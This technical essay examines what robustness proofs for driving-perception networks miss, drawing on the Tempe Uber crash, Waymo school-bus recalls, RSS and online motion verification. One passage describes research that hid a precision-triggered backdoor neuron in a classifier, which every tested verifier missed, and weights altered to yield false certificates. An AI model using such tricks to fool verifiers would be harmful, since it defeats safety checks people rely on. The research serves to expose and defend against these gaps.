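The moves between the four areas relied on the assumption that a car whose network provably labels a sign "no vehicle" does not brake for it. A proof of local robustness establishes only that one network, computed in exact arithmetic, gives every image in a ball the same label as the image at the centre. The car can still behave hazardously if that label is wrong, if the hazard depends on later frames or other parts of the car, or if the car's computer rounds its numbers.

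### A wrong label at the centre

The usual robustness property doesn't require the network's label to be correct. If the network labels an image of the side of a white lorry "no vehicle" by a wide margin, the verifier will probably prove quickly that it gives the same wrong label throughout the ball around that image.

A wrong label that is robust to sensor noise is worse than an ordinary mistake. If the label were fragile, a little noise might correct it in the next frame and give the tracking software a correct label to use.

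The 820 balls of the running example do not have this problem, because the developers had checked that the network labelled all 1,000 signs correctly. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, builds the same check into a measure called verified robust accuracy, which counts a test image only if its label is both certified and correct. The check depends on the accuracy of the human labels, and it becomes laborious when a fleet delivers millions of unlabelled images, because someone has to look at the image at the centre of each ball.

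A proof of global robustness has no centre points for developers to inspect. Suppose a confidence-based proof covered 9,000 of 10,000 new crops, and 1 per cent of those 9,000 were labelled wrongly. The sample would then contain 90 robustly wrong crops, which the developers could find only by labelling the crops by hand.

Mislabelling the lorry is a performance insufficiency if the developers' requirements include white lorries, and an insufficiency of specification if they do not, with or without the proof.

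### A true label that changes inside the ball

Even if the network classifies the centre image correctly, the ball around it may contain an image that shows something else. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such an image an *invariance adversarial example*. People give the altered image a new label, but the network keeps the old one. A verifier cannot report this as a counterexample, because it checks that the network's label stays the same throughout the ball.

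The team tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, because it was the only vision task on which anyone had achieved robustness at a large radius. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training images of other digits for the one that matched it most closely after small shifts and rotations, then used that image to alter the test digit within the radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of the labellers agreed on a new label.

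At a radius of 0.4, where each pixel may change by up to 40 per cent of the brightness range, the program succeeded on 37 per cent of its images and the researcher on 88 per cent. At 0.3, the figures were 21 and 26 per cent. People almost always agreed on the unaltered digits, so careless labelling did not cause the disagreement.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network proven to keep at least 87 per cent accuracy on the test set under any change within the radius of 0.4. It gave the program's 100 images their original label 96 per cent of the time, which is consistent with the proof. But its labels matched the people's on only 63 per cent of these images and on only 12 per cent of the hand-made ones. The proof was mathematically correct, but it relied on the false assumption that no permitted change alters the digit.

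Training for robustness made the problem worse. At radius 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33 per cent of the successfully altered images, and a network trained to withstand changes of that size agreed on none of them. These percentages come from only about 20 images, but the team found the same trend across networks trained for increasing radii.

Measurements of the distance between classes do not rule out a hazardous scenario inside the verified domain. Yang and colleagues found no two MNIST training images of different digits closer than 0.737, so a ball of radius 0.4 around one digit contains no training image of another. People still saw other digits in some of the images inside such a ball. Tramèr and colleagues explain that MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and that even an infinite dataset of this kind might lack the shapes in between. A collection of road images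 could have similar gaps.

The paper proves that constructing a distance that matches human perception, to replace pixel difference, is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Anyone who had such a distance could classify each image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

Later work has refined the problem but not solved it. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) separates changes that alter the true label from those that don't. In its analysis of a simple model, the changes that fool an ordinary classifier exploit spurious features, while those that fool a robust classifier alter the features that define the class. A counterexample to a robust network at a large radius may therefore be an image whose true class has changed, in which case the network would be right to change its label. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial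 Examples* (2023) reported that no existing method improved robustness to invariance-based examples while keeping robustness to ordinary perturbations.

For road signs in daylight, a radius of 2/255 is too small for this to matter much. Tramèr and colleagues cite far larger changes to photographs, such as 16/255 to make a cat look like a shower-curtain print and 25/255 to fool people on CIFAR-10.

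At night, a verified ball might contain a hazardous scenario. If nearly every pixel in a crop of an unlit sign is between 2/255 and 4/255, changes of two brightness steps are enough to erase the sign and draw the faint outline of a dark car in its place. The ball around the sign then also contains a picture of a car, and the proof guarantees the label "no vehicle" for both. The coverage estimate showed that new images are most likely to fall inside the balls around such low-contrast crops, so the labels may be least reliable in the small part of real driving that the balls cover. The correct label also depends on what is actually on the road, even if a person could not recognise it in the image.

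The fault here is in the requirement that the label must not change within the radius. ISO counts requirements derived during analysis as part of the specification, so a radius that is too large for some images is an insufficiency of specification. The developers could set each image's radius according to its contrast, or leave out the darkest crops.

### One frame and the whole approach

A proof about one frame can also be correct, with a correct label throughout, and still miss a hazard that develops over several seconds. For example, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk.

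The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. It classified her first as a vehicle and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated an unknown object as stationary and expected a newly classified bicyclist in a traffic lane to ride along the lane. So although it tracked her until the crash, it never correctly predicted that she would cross in front of the car.

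The design also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The system could still infer from such a person's movement that she was crossing, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

The car recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. The developers had built in a one-second pause before hard emergency braking because they feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. If braking within the car's limits could no longer prevent the collision after the pause, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The NTSB also found that the operator was looking at a phone streaming a television show, and that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact.

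A robustness proof would have shown that sensor noise did not change the network's label for a given frame, whether that label was "vehicle", which was wrong, or "bicyclist", which was fairly reasonable for a woman with a bicycle. Both proofs could have been valid for frames from the same approach, and neither would have shown that the system erased her tracking history when the label changed. The classification also used lidar and radar, which a proof about a camera network would not have covered.

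The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so the case fits ISO 21448 better than ISO 26262. The unstable classification was a performance insufficiency. The rule that discarded the history when the class changed was an insufficiency of specification, as was the missing goal for people away from crosswalks. ISO's term *multiple-point functional insufficiency* describes the unstable classification and the rule well, because the rule does no harm if the class never changes, and a changing class does much less harm if the system keeps the history. Uber changed the rule after the crash. Fortune (2019), citing the NTSB's findings, reported Uber's claim that its new software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, though Uber made this claim about a crash it already knew.

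### A correct label and a wrong manoeuvre

The car may also do the wrong thing even when the camera network is right in every frame. In the running example, the network may correctly label a sign "no vehicle", but if the radar alone can trigger the brakes, a false radar echo will still stop the car, and a proof about the camera network does not rule this out.

A recall by the robotaxi company Waymo shows the same gap in the driving policy, the rules that determine a car's actions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on while the bus was still signaling. Waymo had designed its cars not to impede "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus,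 the software could determine that the car was impeding that bus or another priority vehicle and should therefore move.

The rule about priority vehicles had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour, which began with the release of 20 August 2025. That release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars so that moving out of the way no longer took precedence over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

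A robustness proof would have been almost useless against this failure. Suppose a verifier had proved that the label "school bus with stop arm extended" withstands every small change to thousands of images. The cars had already recognised a reason to stop and passed the buses anyway, so the proof would not have made them stop. If the August release, which introduced the hazard, left the perception network unchanged, the proof would have remained valid and might have reassured an assessor.

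The recall looks like a clear case of insufficient specification, because the developers had not settled which rule takes priority when two conflict. It is probably also a multiple-point insufficiency, since the old rule led to hazardous behaviour only in combination with the new prediction method. Both classifications assume that the code did what its developers intended. If the requirements had given the correct order of priority and a programmer had reversed it in the code, the car's passing the bus would fall under ISO 26262 instead.

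Removing the conflict did not end the incidents. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses, five of them after Waymo reassured the district about software updates in a letter of 5 November. Some of those five cars may not have had the update yet, but that does not explain an incident on 12 January 2026, for which NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings. The car stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. ISO 21448 covers remote assistance when it can lead to a hazard, so this human error falls within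 its scope.

A later Waymo recall shows even more clearly that a car can detect a hazard and still respond unsafely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads the car may slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross.

### Exact arithmetic and the car's computer

Most verifiers assume that a network computes with real numbers, but a computer usually runs it in *floating-point* arithmetic. This keeps a fixed number of significant digits (24 binary digits in the common 32-bit format) and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because the first sum is rounded back to 16,777,216. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1.

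The order of arithmetic operations can differ between machines and even between runs. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural-network computations despite such differences, attributes the variation to how software splits up sums, merges operations and schedules work. A proof about the mathematical network can therefore fail to hold for the network running in the car.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding error to attack MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to find a counterexample whenever one exists. They darkened each test image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then had the verifier find the least favourable image in the neighbourhood. They made random changes to that image, each at most 0.0000002 of the brightness range, looking for a version that rounding error would cause the network to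 label differently. They tested 32 digits and 32 small photographs on five implementations of the same network calculations and found a false certificate in 82 of the 320 cases. The implementation with the largest rounding errors, a fast method for graphics processors, failed on 25 of the 32 photographs.

Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary is not guaranteed to solve the problem, because nobody knows in advance how large the verifier's error is.

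Many newer verifiers round their calculations in the safe direction, so their bounds are correct for the real-number network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call this *theoretical soundness* and distinguish it from *practical soundness*, which requires the bounds to hold for the network as deployed. To show the difference, they hid a detector in a digit classifier. The detector is a single neuron that adds numbers like those in the example above, so its output depends on the precision or the order of the calculation. The network switches to wrong labels if that output has a certain value. One such network was 98.11 per cent accurate on a graphics processor when it handled ten images at a time, but 0.11 per cent accurate when it handled one.

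They then gave five of these networks to ten verifier configurations, including three of β-CROWN, a component of the α,β-CROWN tool that won the 2026 competition. Every configuration missed the backdoor that reacts to precision and the hardest of the three that react to order. None of the eight environments in the study triggered the order-based one, so missing it is less alarming than it sounds.

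Under ISO 21448, it matters greatly whether someone planted the error. Murray looked for false certificates on three ordinarily trained networks and found them only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii people use in practice, a search among ordinary 8-bit images refuted no certificate. Murray then altered the weights, adding a huge constant in one layer and subtracting it in the next. In exact arithmetic the two nearly cancel, but the rounding errors from the large numbers remain. The search now refuted 24, 204 and 370 certificates on the three networks, although each network had lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

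Rounding is thus a small risk for an honestly trained network in 32-bit arithmetic, and the running example suggests why. Its single weighted sum had 4,096 terms, absolute weights adding up to 40 and a lowest score of about 0.19. By the standard worst-case estimate, the rounding error at 32 bits is at most 0.02, which is below the lowest score, so the proof still holds. At 16 bits the same estimate is many times larger than the score, so it no longer guarantees that the proof holds. Murray's false certificates likewise appeared at radii thousands of times larger with 16-bit arithmetic. Car makers who shrink a network to fit a cheaper chip should therefore verify the shrunken version.

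They also have an advantage over a data centre operator because they choose the chip and can freeze the software. According to Szász and colleagues, a verifier that passes bounds from layer to layer is practically sound if the order of operations is fixed and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. Murray's certifier instead computes how far rounding can move the outputs for any input in the ball, and requires that much extra margin. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps, so that rounding the output to the nearest permitted value eliminates the error.

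ISO 21448's categories fit this failure badly. The same wrong label on an image can fall under any of three standards, depending on how it arose. A processor that rounds as its manual describes has no fault, but its coarse arithmetic could be called a performance insufficiency, since ISO 21448 gives "limited calculation performance" as an example, though that probably refers to speed. If a compiler reorders a sum against the developers' instructions, ISO 26262 applies. A hidden detector neuron is an attack, which ISO 21448 leaves to ISO/SAE 21434.

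### What a property about braking distance would need

Defenders of verification can reply that these failures show the weakness of one property, "the label does not change". Engineers could instead use a verifier to prove that the car always starts braking in time, which would close several of the gaps at once.

The Tempe crash provides numbers for such a property. Let v be the car's speed, a its strongest permitted braking and j the fastest permitted rise in braking. The distance the car needs to stop is

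S(v) = v²/(2a) + va/(2j) − a³/(24j²).

The first term is the stopping distance at constant braking, and the other two account for the time the brakes take to reach full force. According to the NTSB, Uber's software capped braking at 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph (20.1 m/s). For every approach in the model, the property requires the car to begin a full stop while it is still more than S(v) from the point where the person will cross.

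At a steady 45 mph, a car covers 42 metres in 2.1 seconds. The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so it had about 3.5 seconds to predict her path. A camera running at 30 frames per second captures 105 frames in that time. The braking property allows the network to be wrong in all of them, as long as the car then decides to brake. The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was only 21 to 24 metres away.

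Czarnecki and Kuwajima show how to derive a requirement on the network from such a vehicle-level hazard. They start with hazardous behaviour, such as an interruption of braking when the car needs to brake, and work backwards through a model of the system to the broadest set of error sequences that would cause it. Where the exact set is too hard to compute, they accept a larger one that includes some harmless sequences. The resulting requirement could be a limit on the total duration of missed detections, which a verifier would have to check over sequences of frames.

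Besides the network, the model has to contain the car's motion, the limits on the brakes, every delay, the tracker, the path prediction and the driving policy. Some of these details are easy to get wrong. Police in Tempe determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. A modeller who used this figure and ignored the software's limits would calculate a stopping distance of 22 metres, about half the real one, and could prove that an unsafe car was safe. The model also needs the road friction, which the images do not show.

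The model must also generate the images. Each image then comes from a scene in which a pedestrian either is or is not present, so the correct answer no longer depends on the label at the centre of a ball. If the generated images resemble what the camera would see, this removes both the robustly wrong centre and the label that changes on the way to the edge. The arithmetic must still match that of the car's computer.

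The remaining gap is in the specification. Somebody has to define how pedestrians move in the model, and if Uber's engineers had assumed that people cross only at crosswalks, the verifier could have proved the braking property for a car that would still have hit the woman in Tempe. The school bus property is easy to write, since the car must stay where it is while the stop arm is out. But the verifier would have found Waymo's September failure only if the model had included the new prediction method and the rule about priority vehicles. To find the January failure, the verifier would also have needed the model to include a remote assistant who can give the wrong answer.

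## Can verification cover scenarios that nobody listed?

Proofs about image labels cover only inputs close to recorded images, but proofs about how a car moves can cover a much wider range of situations. A car on a motorway may brake hard because of a deer, a lost mattress or a wasp in the car, and a list of scenarios would need an entry for each. Whether the car behind can stop in time depends on how hard the first car brakes, whatever the cause. A proof that holds for all braking up to some limit therefore also covers braking within that limit from causes that nobody has imagined.

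Pek, Koschi and Althoff make this argument about traffic as a whole in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*. All situations differ, and even sorting them into groups would leave too many to verify in practice. The framework instead has the car check each planned movement while driving.

Such proofs rest on assumptions. If a proof is correct, no scenario that satisfies all of its assumptions leads to the hazardous behaviour it rules out, so any unknown scenario that does lead to that behaviour must break at least one assumption. The same logic applies to the 820 proved balls of the running example, but those covered only about 0.12 per cent of fresh crops, whereas a few inequalities about speed and braking can cover a large share of ordinary traffic.

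### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) concede that no car can rule out every accident. For example, a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop another car from steering into it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never *causes* an accident. It turns tort law's duty of reasonable care into five rules, including not hitting the car in front and taking care where visibility is limited.

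For two cars driving in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car and ρ (rho) the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during the response time and then brakes by at least b, while the front car brakes by at most B. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it reacts, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance that the front car covers while it brakes.

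Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, so the values here are only illustrative. If both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the safe gap is 15 + 0.25 + 96.1 − 56.25, or about 55 metres.

The first part of the proof assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and d is just large enough to prevent a collision at the end. The second part extends this to a whole journey. Whenever the gap shrinks to d, the rear car must respond within ρ and then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Each such episode ends without a collision, and the next one starts from a safe gap.

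The rule also works with any number of cars. The car computes a separate acceleration limit for each neighbour and obeys the strictest. These limits cannot contradict each other, unlike the two rules in the Waymo software that required a car both to stay behind the school bus and to get out of its way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a designer could easily lose this property. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, a car between a braking car and a fast one would have to brake and speed up at the same time.

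*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine control decisions with continuous motion, to check the proof for cars in line. The project also translated the model into Python in a way that preserves the proof, and ran the code in a simulator. Monitors derived from the model check whether the simulated cars move as the model assumes.

The gap is very sensitive to the assumptions:

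| Change to the example | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| none | 55 m |
| front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 66 m |
| response time of 1 s | 77 m |
| front car can stop dead | 111 m |
| rear car only manages 3 m/s² | 119 m |

Suppose the rear car keeps its 55 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. In the worst case the formula allows for the rear car, it hits the front car at about 38 km/h. If the front car runs into a stationary lorry and stops dead, the rear car hits it at about 85 km/h. The developers could set B to infinity to cover the lorry, but the rear car would then treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because it prevents a normal flow of traffic.

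Verification thus covers a front car that brakes because of a deer, a mattress or a wasp, as long as it does nothing more than brake. It does not cover the mattress itself, which may come to rest much faster than any car can brake. For rear-end collisions, the unknown hazardous scenarios are now those in which something ahead stops too quickly, the tyres do not grip well enough, or the car has the wrong speed or distance. The table shows that friction matters at least as much as the other driver's behaviour. A developer can set b lower for wet or icy roads, but the car then has to detect those conditions.

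### Checking every plan against all legal traffic

RSS prescribes a response for each situation. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a method from the Technical University of Munich that does not restrict the car's planner but verifies each plan before the car carries it out. The resulting guarantee, called *legal safety*, is that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. In critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic, the car executed only safe movements, even with a planner that did not take other road users into account.

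Pek and Althoff describe the procedure in detail in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. A planner proposes a movement for the next few seconds, usually based on what other road users will most likely do. The verifier then computes the whole area that each road user could legally occupy at each future moment. For a pedestrian, this area grows in every direction they may walk. If the planned movement enters one of these areas, the verifier finds the *time-to-react*, the last moment at which the car can still avoid that area.

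From that moment, the verifier plans an emergency manoeuvre, either braking or swerving into the next lane. The manoeuvre must end in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place. The car may follow the proposed movement only if such a manoeuvre exists, and only up to the time-to-react. If the verifier finds none in the next planning cycle, the car carries out the manoeuvre it already has. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe, and each cycle leaves it with a safe plan, so by induction it always has one.

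The safety layer, unlike a proof about an unchanged network, changes what the car does, so it can make hazardous scenarios harmless, including ones that no engineer described.

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car stayed safe in all of them. In one, a deliberately malicious planner chose random speeds and weaved from side to side while a foam dummy car blocked the lane. The verifier let the car continue for 7 seconds, then stopped it directly in front of the dummy. In another, a car cut in from the next lane and braked hard, and the test car swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, a pedestrian stepped into the lane at 1.5 m/s, and the car swerved left with a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s², the highest of all the experiments. Verifying these three scenarios took between 13 and 26 milliseconds. But the car that cut in existed only in the test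 car's model of its surroundings, so that experiment did not test whether the cameras would detect it.

The verifier might also have intervened so often that nobody would want to ride in the car. To find out, the team recorded four drives by a human driver on a 17-kilometre route near Munich in afternoon traffic and applied the verifier to the recordings. On the drive with the most interventions, it verified 6,056 of 6,157 situations (98.36 per cent). The team examined the other 101 by hand. Their percentages correspond to these numbers:

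| Reason for the intervention | Number | Justified |
|---|---|---|
| driver too close to the car in front | 26 | yes |
| high uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | yes |
| pedestrian suddenly on the road | 3 | yes |
| right-of-way rules missing from the model | 33 | no |
| numerical failure of the solver | 14 | no |
| car ahead left the mapped area | 7 | no |

More than half of the interventions were therefore unnecessary, though they were mild. The longest lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30 per cent. The figures don't include a miss rate because the team classified only the interventions, not the situations that the verifier had passed.

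Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024) have since developed a method that determines whether and how the car can repair a plan that breaks a traffic rule. Repairing the plan takes less computation than planning again from scratch. They tested the method in simulators and on a real vehicle.

### Lawful traffic and safe traffic

Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other road users follow common-sense rules, which they may not do. Their own guarantee also depends on how others behave, although its prediction can adjust when an individual road user breaks a rule. They write that the car would not be accountable for a collision that results from somebody cutting it off or crashing into the tail of a queue.

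That may satisfy a court, but ISO 21448 is about risk rather than blame. People cut in too closely, and a developer who knows this but still specifies the car on the assumption that traffic is lawful has arguably left an insufficiency in the specification. The unknown hazardous scenarios then include every unlawful movement to which the car cannot adjust in time. Such scenarios are not unusual, though there may well be fewer of them than there would be without the safety layer.

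The parameters matter as much as the law. In the experiments, the prediction capped pedestrian speed at 2 m/s. At that speed a pedestrian can move up to 6 metres in 3 seconds, but a child running after a ball at 4 m/s can move 12 metres. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, Benjamin Heydecker of University College London fairly described the 2020 guarantee as collision-free travel in "certain specified road and traffic environments".

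The method also assumes that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view, and it relies on the perception system to classify each one. The car in Tempe kept changing its classification of the woman. Set-based prediction would have avoided one of that car's weaknesses, because it covers all legal paths instead of only the most likely one. But if the perception system had classified her as a cyclist riding along the lane, the set of legal movements might still have left out the path she took.

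### Proofs that assume something about perception

RSS and online verification rely on perception for facts about the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues support those facts with a separate statistical argument that combines several sensing systems and, they say, needs about 100,000 hours of driving data. Another option is to include a bound on perception errors in the proof. The proof then shows that the car does not collide if the errors stay within the bound, and engineers have to show separately that the real network stays within it.

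An example shows where the bound comes from. A car approaches a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s. Its camera can detect the vehicle from 80 metres away, its brakes provide 5 m/s², and the delay between the decision and full braking is 0.3 seconds. The car needs 40 metres to brake and covers another 6 during the delay, so it has to decide at least 46 metres away. It covers the 34 metres before that point in 1.7 seconds, during which the camera takes 51 frames. If the tracking software brakes once the network has detected the vehicle in three frames in a row, those three frames must fall somewhere within the 51.

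If the network misses at most 16 of the 51 frames, the car will stop in time. The frames form 17 groups of three, so at least one group has no misses and gives the tracker the three detections in a row that it needs. This limit is stricter than necessary, because the car would also stop in time if the network missed the first 40 frames and detected the vehicle in all the others. A limit on consecutive misses would not be enough. If the network missed every third frame, it would never miss two in a row, but the tracker would never get three detections in a row and the car would never brake.

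Czarnecki and Kuwajima generalise this kind of reasoning with a method that works backwards from hazardous behaviour. They inject the faulty behaviour into a model of the car and the road to see how severe it is, and state the final requirement as an upper limit on how often the hazardous error patterns may occur.

Errors in measured distance work in a similar way. If the measurement is off by at most 5 metres, the car can brake safely when the measured distance is about 52 metres, which is the 46 it needs plus 5 for the error and 0.7 for the distance it covers between two frames. The true distance may then be as much as 57 metres. A looser bound is easier for the network to meet, but the car will brake earlier than it needs to.

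To test the bound on a real network, engineers can record many approaches, measure the true positions with a better instrument, and count the approaches in which the network breaks the bound. The usual accuracy figures cannot replace this count. If a network misses the vehicle in 10 per cent of frames and the misses are independent, the chance that it never detects the vehicle in three successive frames of a 51-frame approach is below one in ten trillion. A network that misses the vehicle in every frame on one approach in ten, perhaps because of low sun, has the same miss rate, but the car fails to brake on one approach in ten.

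A robustness verifier can contribute to the evidence. If it proves that the network detects the vehicle in at least 35 of the 51 recorded frames whatever the sensor noise, then the network stays within the limit of 16 misses for that approach. This proof does not cover another approach with a different vehicle and sky. The proof about braking covers every approach that stays within the limit, listed or not, but the evidence that the network stays within it still comes from recorded approaches. The unknown hazardous scenarios are now those in which the network misses the vehicle in more than 16 frames.

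Using a verifier does not guarantee that a result covers unlisted scenarios. *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, by Bellotti, Berta and colleagues, describes checks on a network that parks a simulated car using 61 lidar distances and some vehicle signals. The verifier Marabou confirmed that the network avoids six dangerous combinations of commands, such as full throttle with a sharp turn towards a parked car. But the team took the inputs from three recorded moments and left ranges of inputs to future work. Because every input was fixed, running the network once on each of the three moments would have given the same six results.

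### A short list of assumptions or a long list of scenarios

An assessor who receives a proof about driving can examine perhaps ten assumptions instead of ten thousand scenarios. Combining conditions adds no assumptions, since the proof covers a wet road with a cyclist and a lorry if each assumption holds. Many assumptions can also be measured. For example, a fleet can record and report each time a car ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s², but no instrument detects when a car meets a scenario that nobody listed.

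A short list of assumptions can still take a lot of work to check, however. "The front car brakes by at most 8 m/s²" is a claim about one number. "The car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view" is just as short, but it can fail under nearly all the triggering conditions that engineers have looked for, from low sun to the car on a trailer, so an assessor would have to go back to scenarios to examine it. An assessor can also examine only the assumptions that are on the list. The RSS formula has no term for the slope of the road, and on a descent of 6 per cent gravity reduces the rear car's braking by about 0.6 m/s². If the developers measured b = 5 on a level test track, they assumed level roads without writing it down.

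He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, doubt that this approach can work for cars that have to drive anywhere, because proofs over all scenarios require computing effort and caution that both grow too fast in such open environments. They also object to methods that make explicit assumptions about the environment, such as sets of possible movements. They propose representing the environment by a probability distribution and proving that the failure rate is below a threshold.

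They are right about proofs over *all* scenarios, but a distribution also contains assumptions, which are harder to see. If the data contain no child running at 4 m/s, the distribution may treat such a child as practically impossible, and nobody reading the safety file would find that assumption written down. If the file stated an explicit limit of 2 m/s, anyone on the assessment team who knows how fast children run could object. For movement, friction and braking, the short list seems clearly better to me than an open list of scenarios. For perception, it mostly renames the old problem, though it also specifies exactly how good perception has to be.

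### Monitors that check whether the proof applies

A proof applies only while the car is inside the verified domain. A *runtime monitor* continuously checks whether the car is inside it and triggers a fallback when the car leaves.

With a few physical inputs, the check can be exact. If a proof holds for speeds up to 30 m/s and gaps above 55 metres, the monitor compares the measured speed and gap with those limits. It has to allow for measurement error, so if the gap sensor may be off by 1 metre, the monitor should require a reading above 56 metres. It then detects every case outside the proven range, unless a sensor error exceeds the allowance.

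An exact check is also possible for the camera network in the running example, using the same comparison with the ball centres that gave the coverage estimate. It takes about 3.4 million subtractions per crop, which a modern chip can do easily, but coverage is so low that the monitor would reject nearly every crop.

Developers therefore turn to looser tests. A nearest-neighbour monitor measures how far the values in one of the network's inner layers are from those of the closest training image. Other *out-of-distribution* detectors use different signs that an image is unfamiliar, such as a low score for the predicted label. All of these detectors test whether an image resembles the training images, so an image can pass without lying in the verified domain or being covered by the proof.

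Each of these detectors has a threshold, and changing it to reduce misses increases false alarms. A common way to compare detectors is to set the threshold so that 5 per cent of familiar images raise a false alarm, then report the share of unfamiliar images that the detector misses. As an invented example, suppose a detector set this way misses 20 per cent of unfamiliar crops, and 2 per cent of all crops are unfamiliar. Of 10,000 crops, 200 are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 160 and misses 40. It also raises 490 false alarms among the other 9,800, so about three out of four alarms are false.

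At 30 crops per second, that is more than one false alarm every second. The developers could make the monitor wait until ten crops in a row look unfamiliar, but at 100 km/h the car covers about 9 metres in that time. Waiting also helps less than it seems to, because successive crops are almost the same and tend to raise false alarms together.

The miss rate is unknown for scenarios that nobody has thought of, because it can only be measured on unfamiliar images that somebody has collected, perhaps of snow, foreign road signs or animals. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of those images may catch all or none of the images of cars on trailers.

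### Leaving the domain as a functional restriction

A monitor with a fallback restricts the use or performance of a function, as ISO's 2019 specification allows, but the car applies the restriction from moment to moment. Like the radar check in the running example, the monitor can act on scenarios that nobody has described. For instance, it can limit the braking force when the image of a car on a trailer looks unfamiliar.

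This works only if the fallback is safe wherever the alarm goes off. For emergency braking, the simplest fallback is to switch the function off and leave braking to the driver. That prevents phantom braking but also removes protection when a real vehicle is ahead, and frequent false alarms would remove it often. A driverless car can't hand over to a driver, and stopping in a tunnel or on a level crossing can be more dangerous than driving on. The alarm also has to come while a safe manoeuvre is still possible. Online verification deals with this by computing the emergency manoeuvre in advance, but an image monitor may raise its alarm too late.

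At parking speed the fallback is much easier. In Bellotti and colleagues' simulations, the parking network often kept the car stationary when they added strong noise to the lidar signal, although they had not trained it to do so. They suggest that the system could then ask the driver to take over. But in one test with less noise, the network gave a dangerous command in 11 per cent of cases.

### Isolating obstacle detection in a freight train

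Railways offer more favourable conditions, because a train cannot swerve and stopping is usually safe. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) proposes a design for freight trains that run without a driver or other staff on ordinary open tracks, where people and animals can get onto the line. The design uses machine learning only for perception. Conventional signalling systems assign routes, and conventional software slows the train when it receives a report of an obstacle and speeds it up again when the track is clear.

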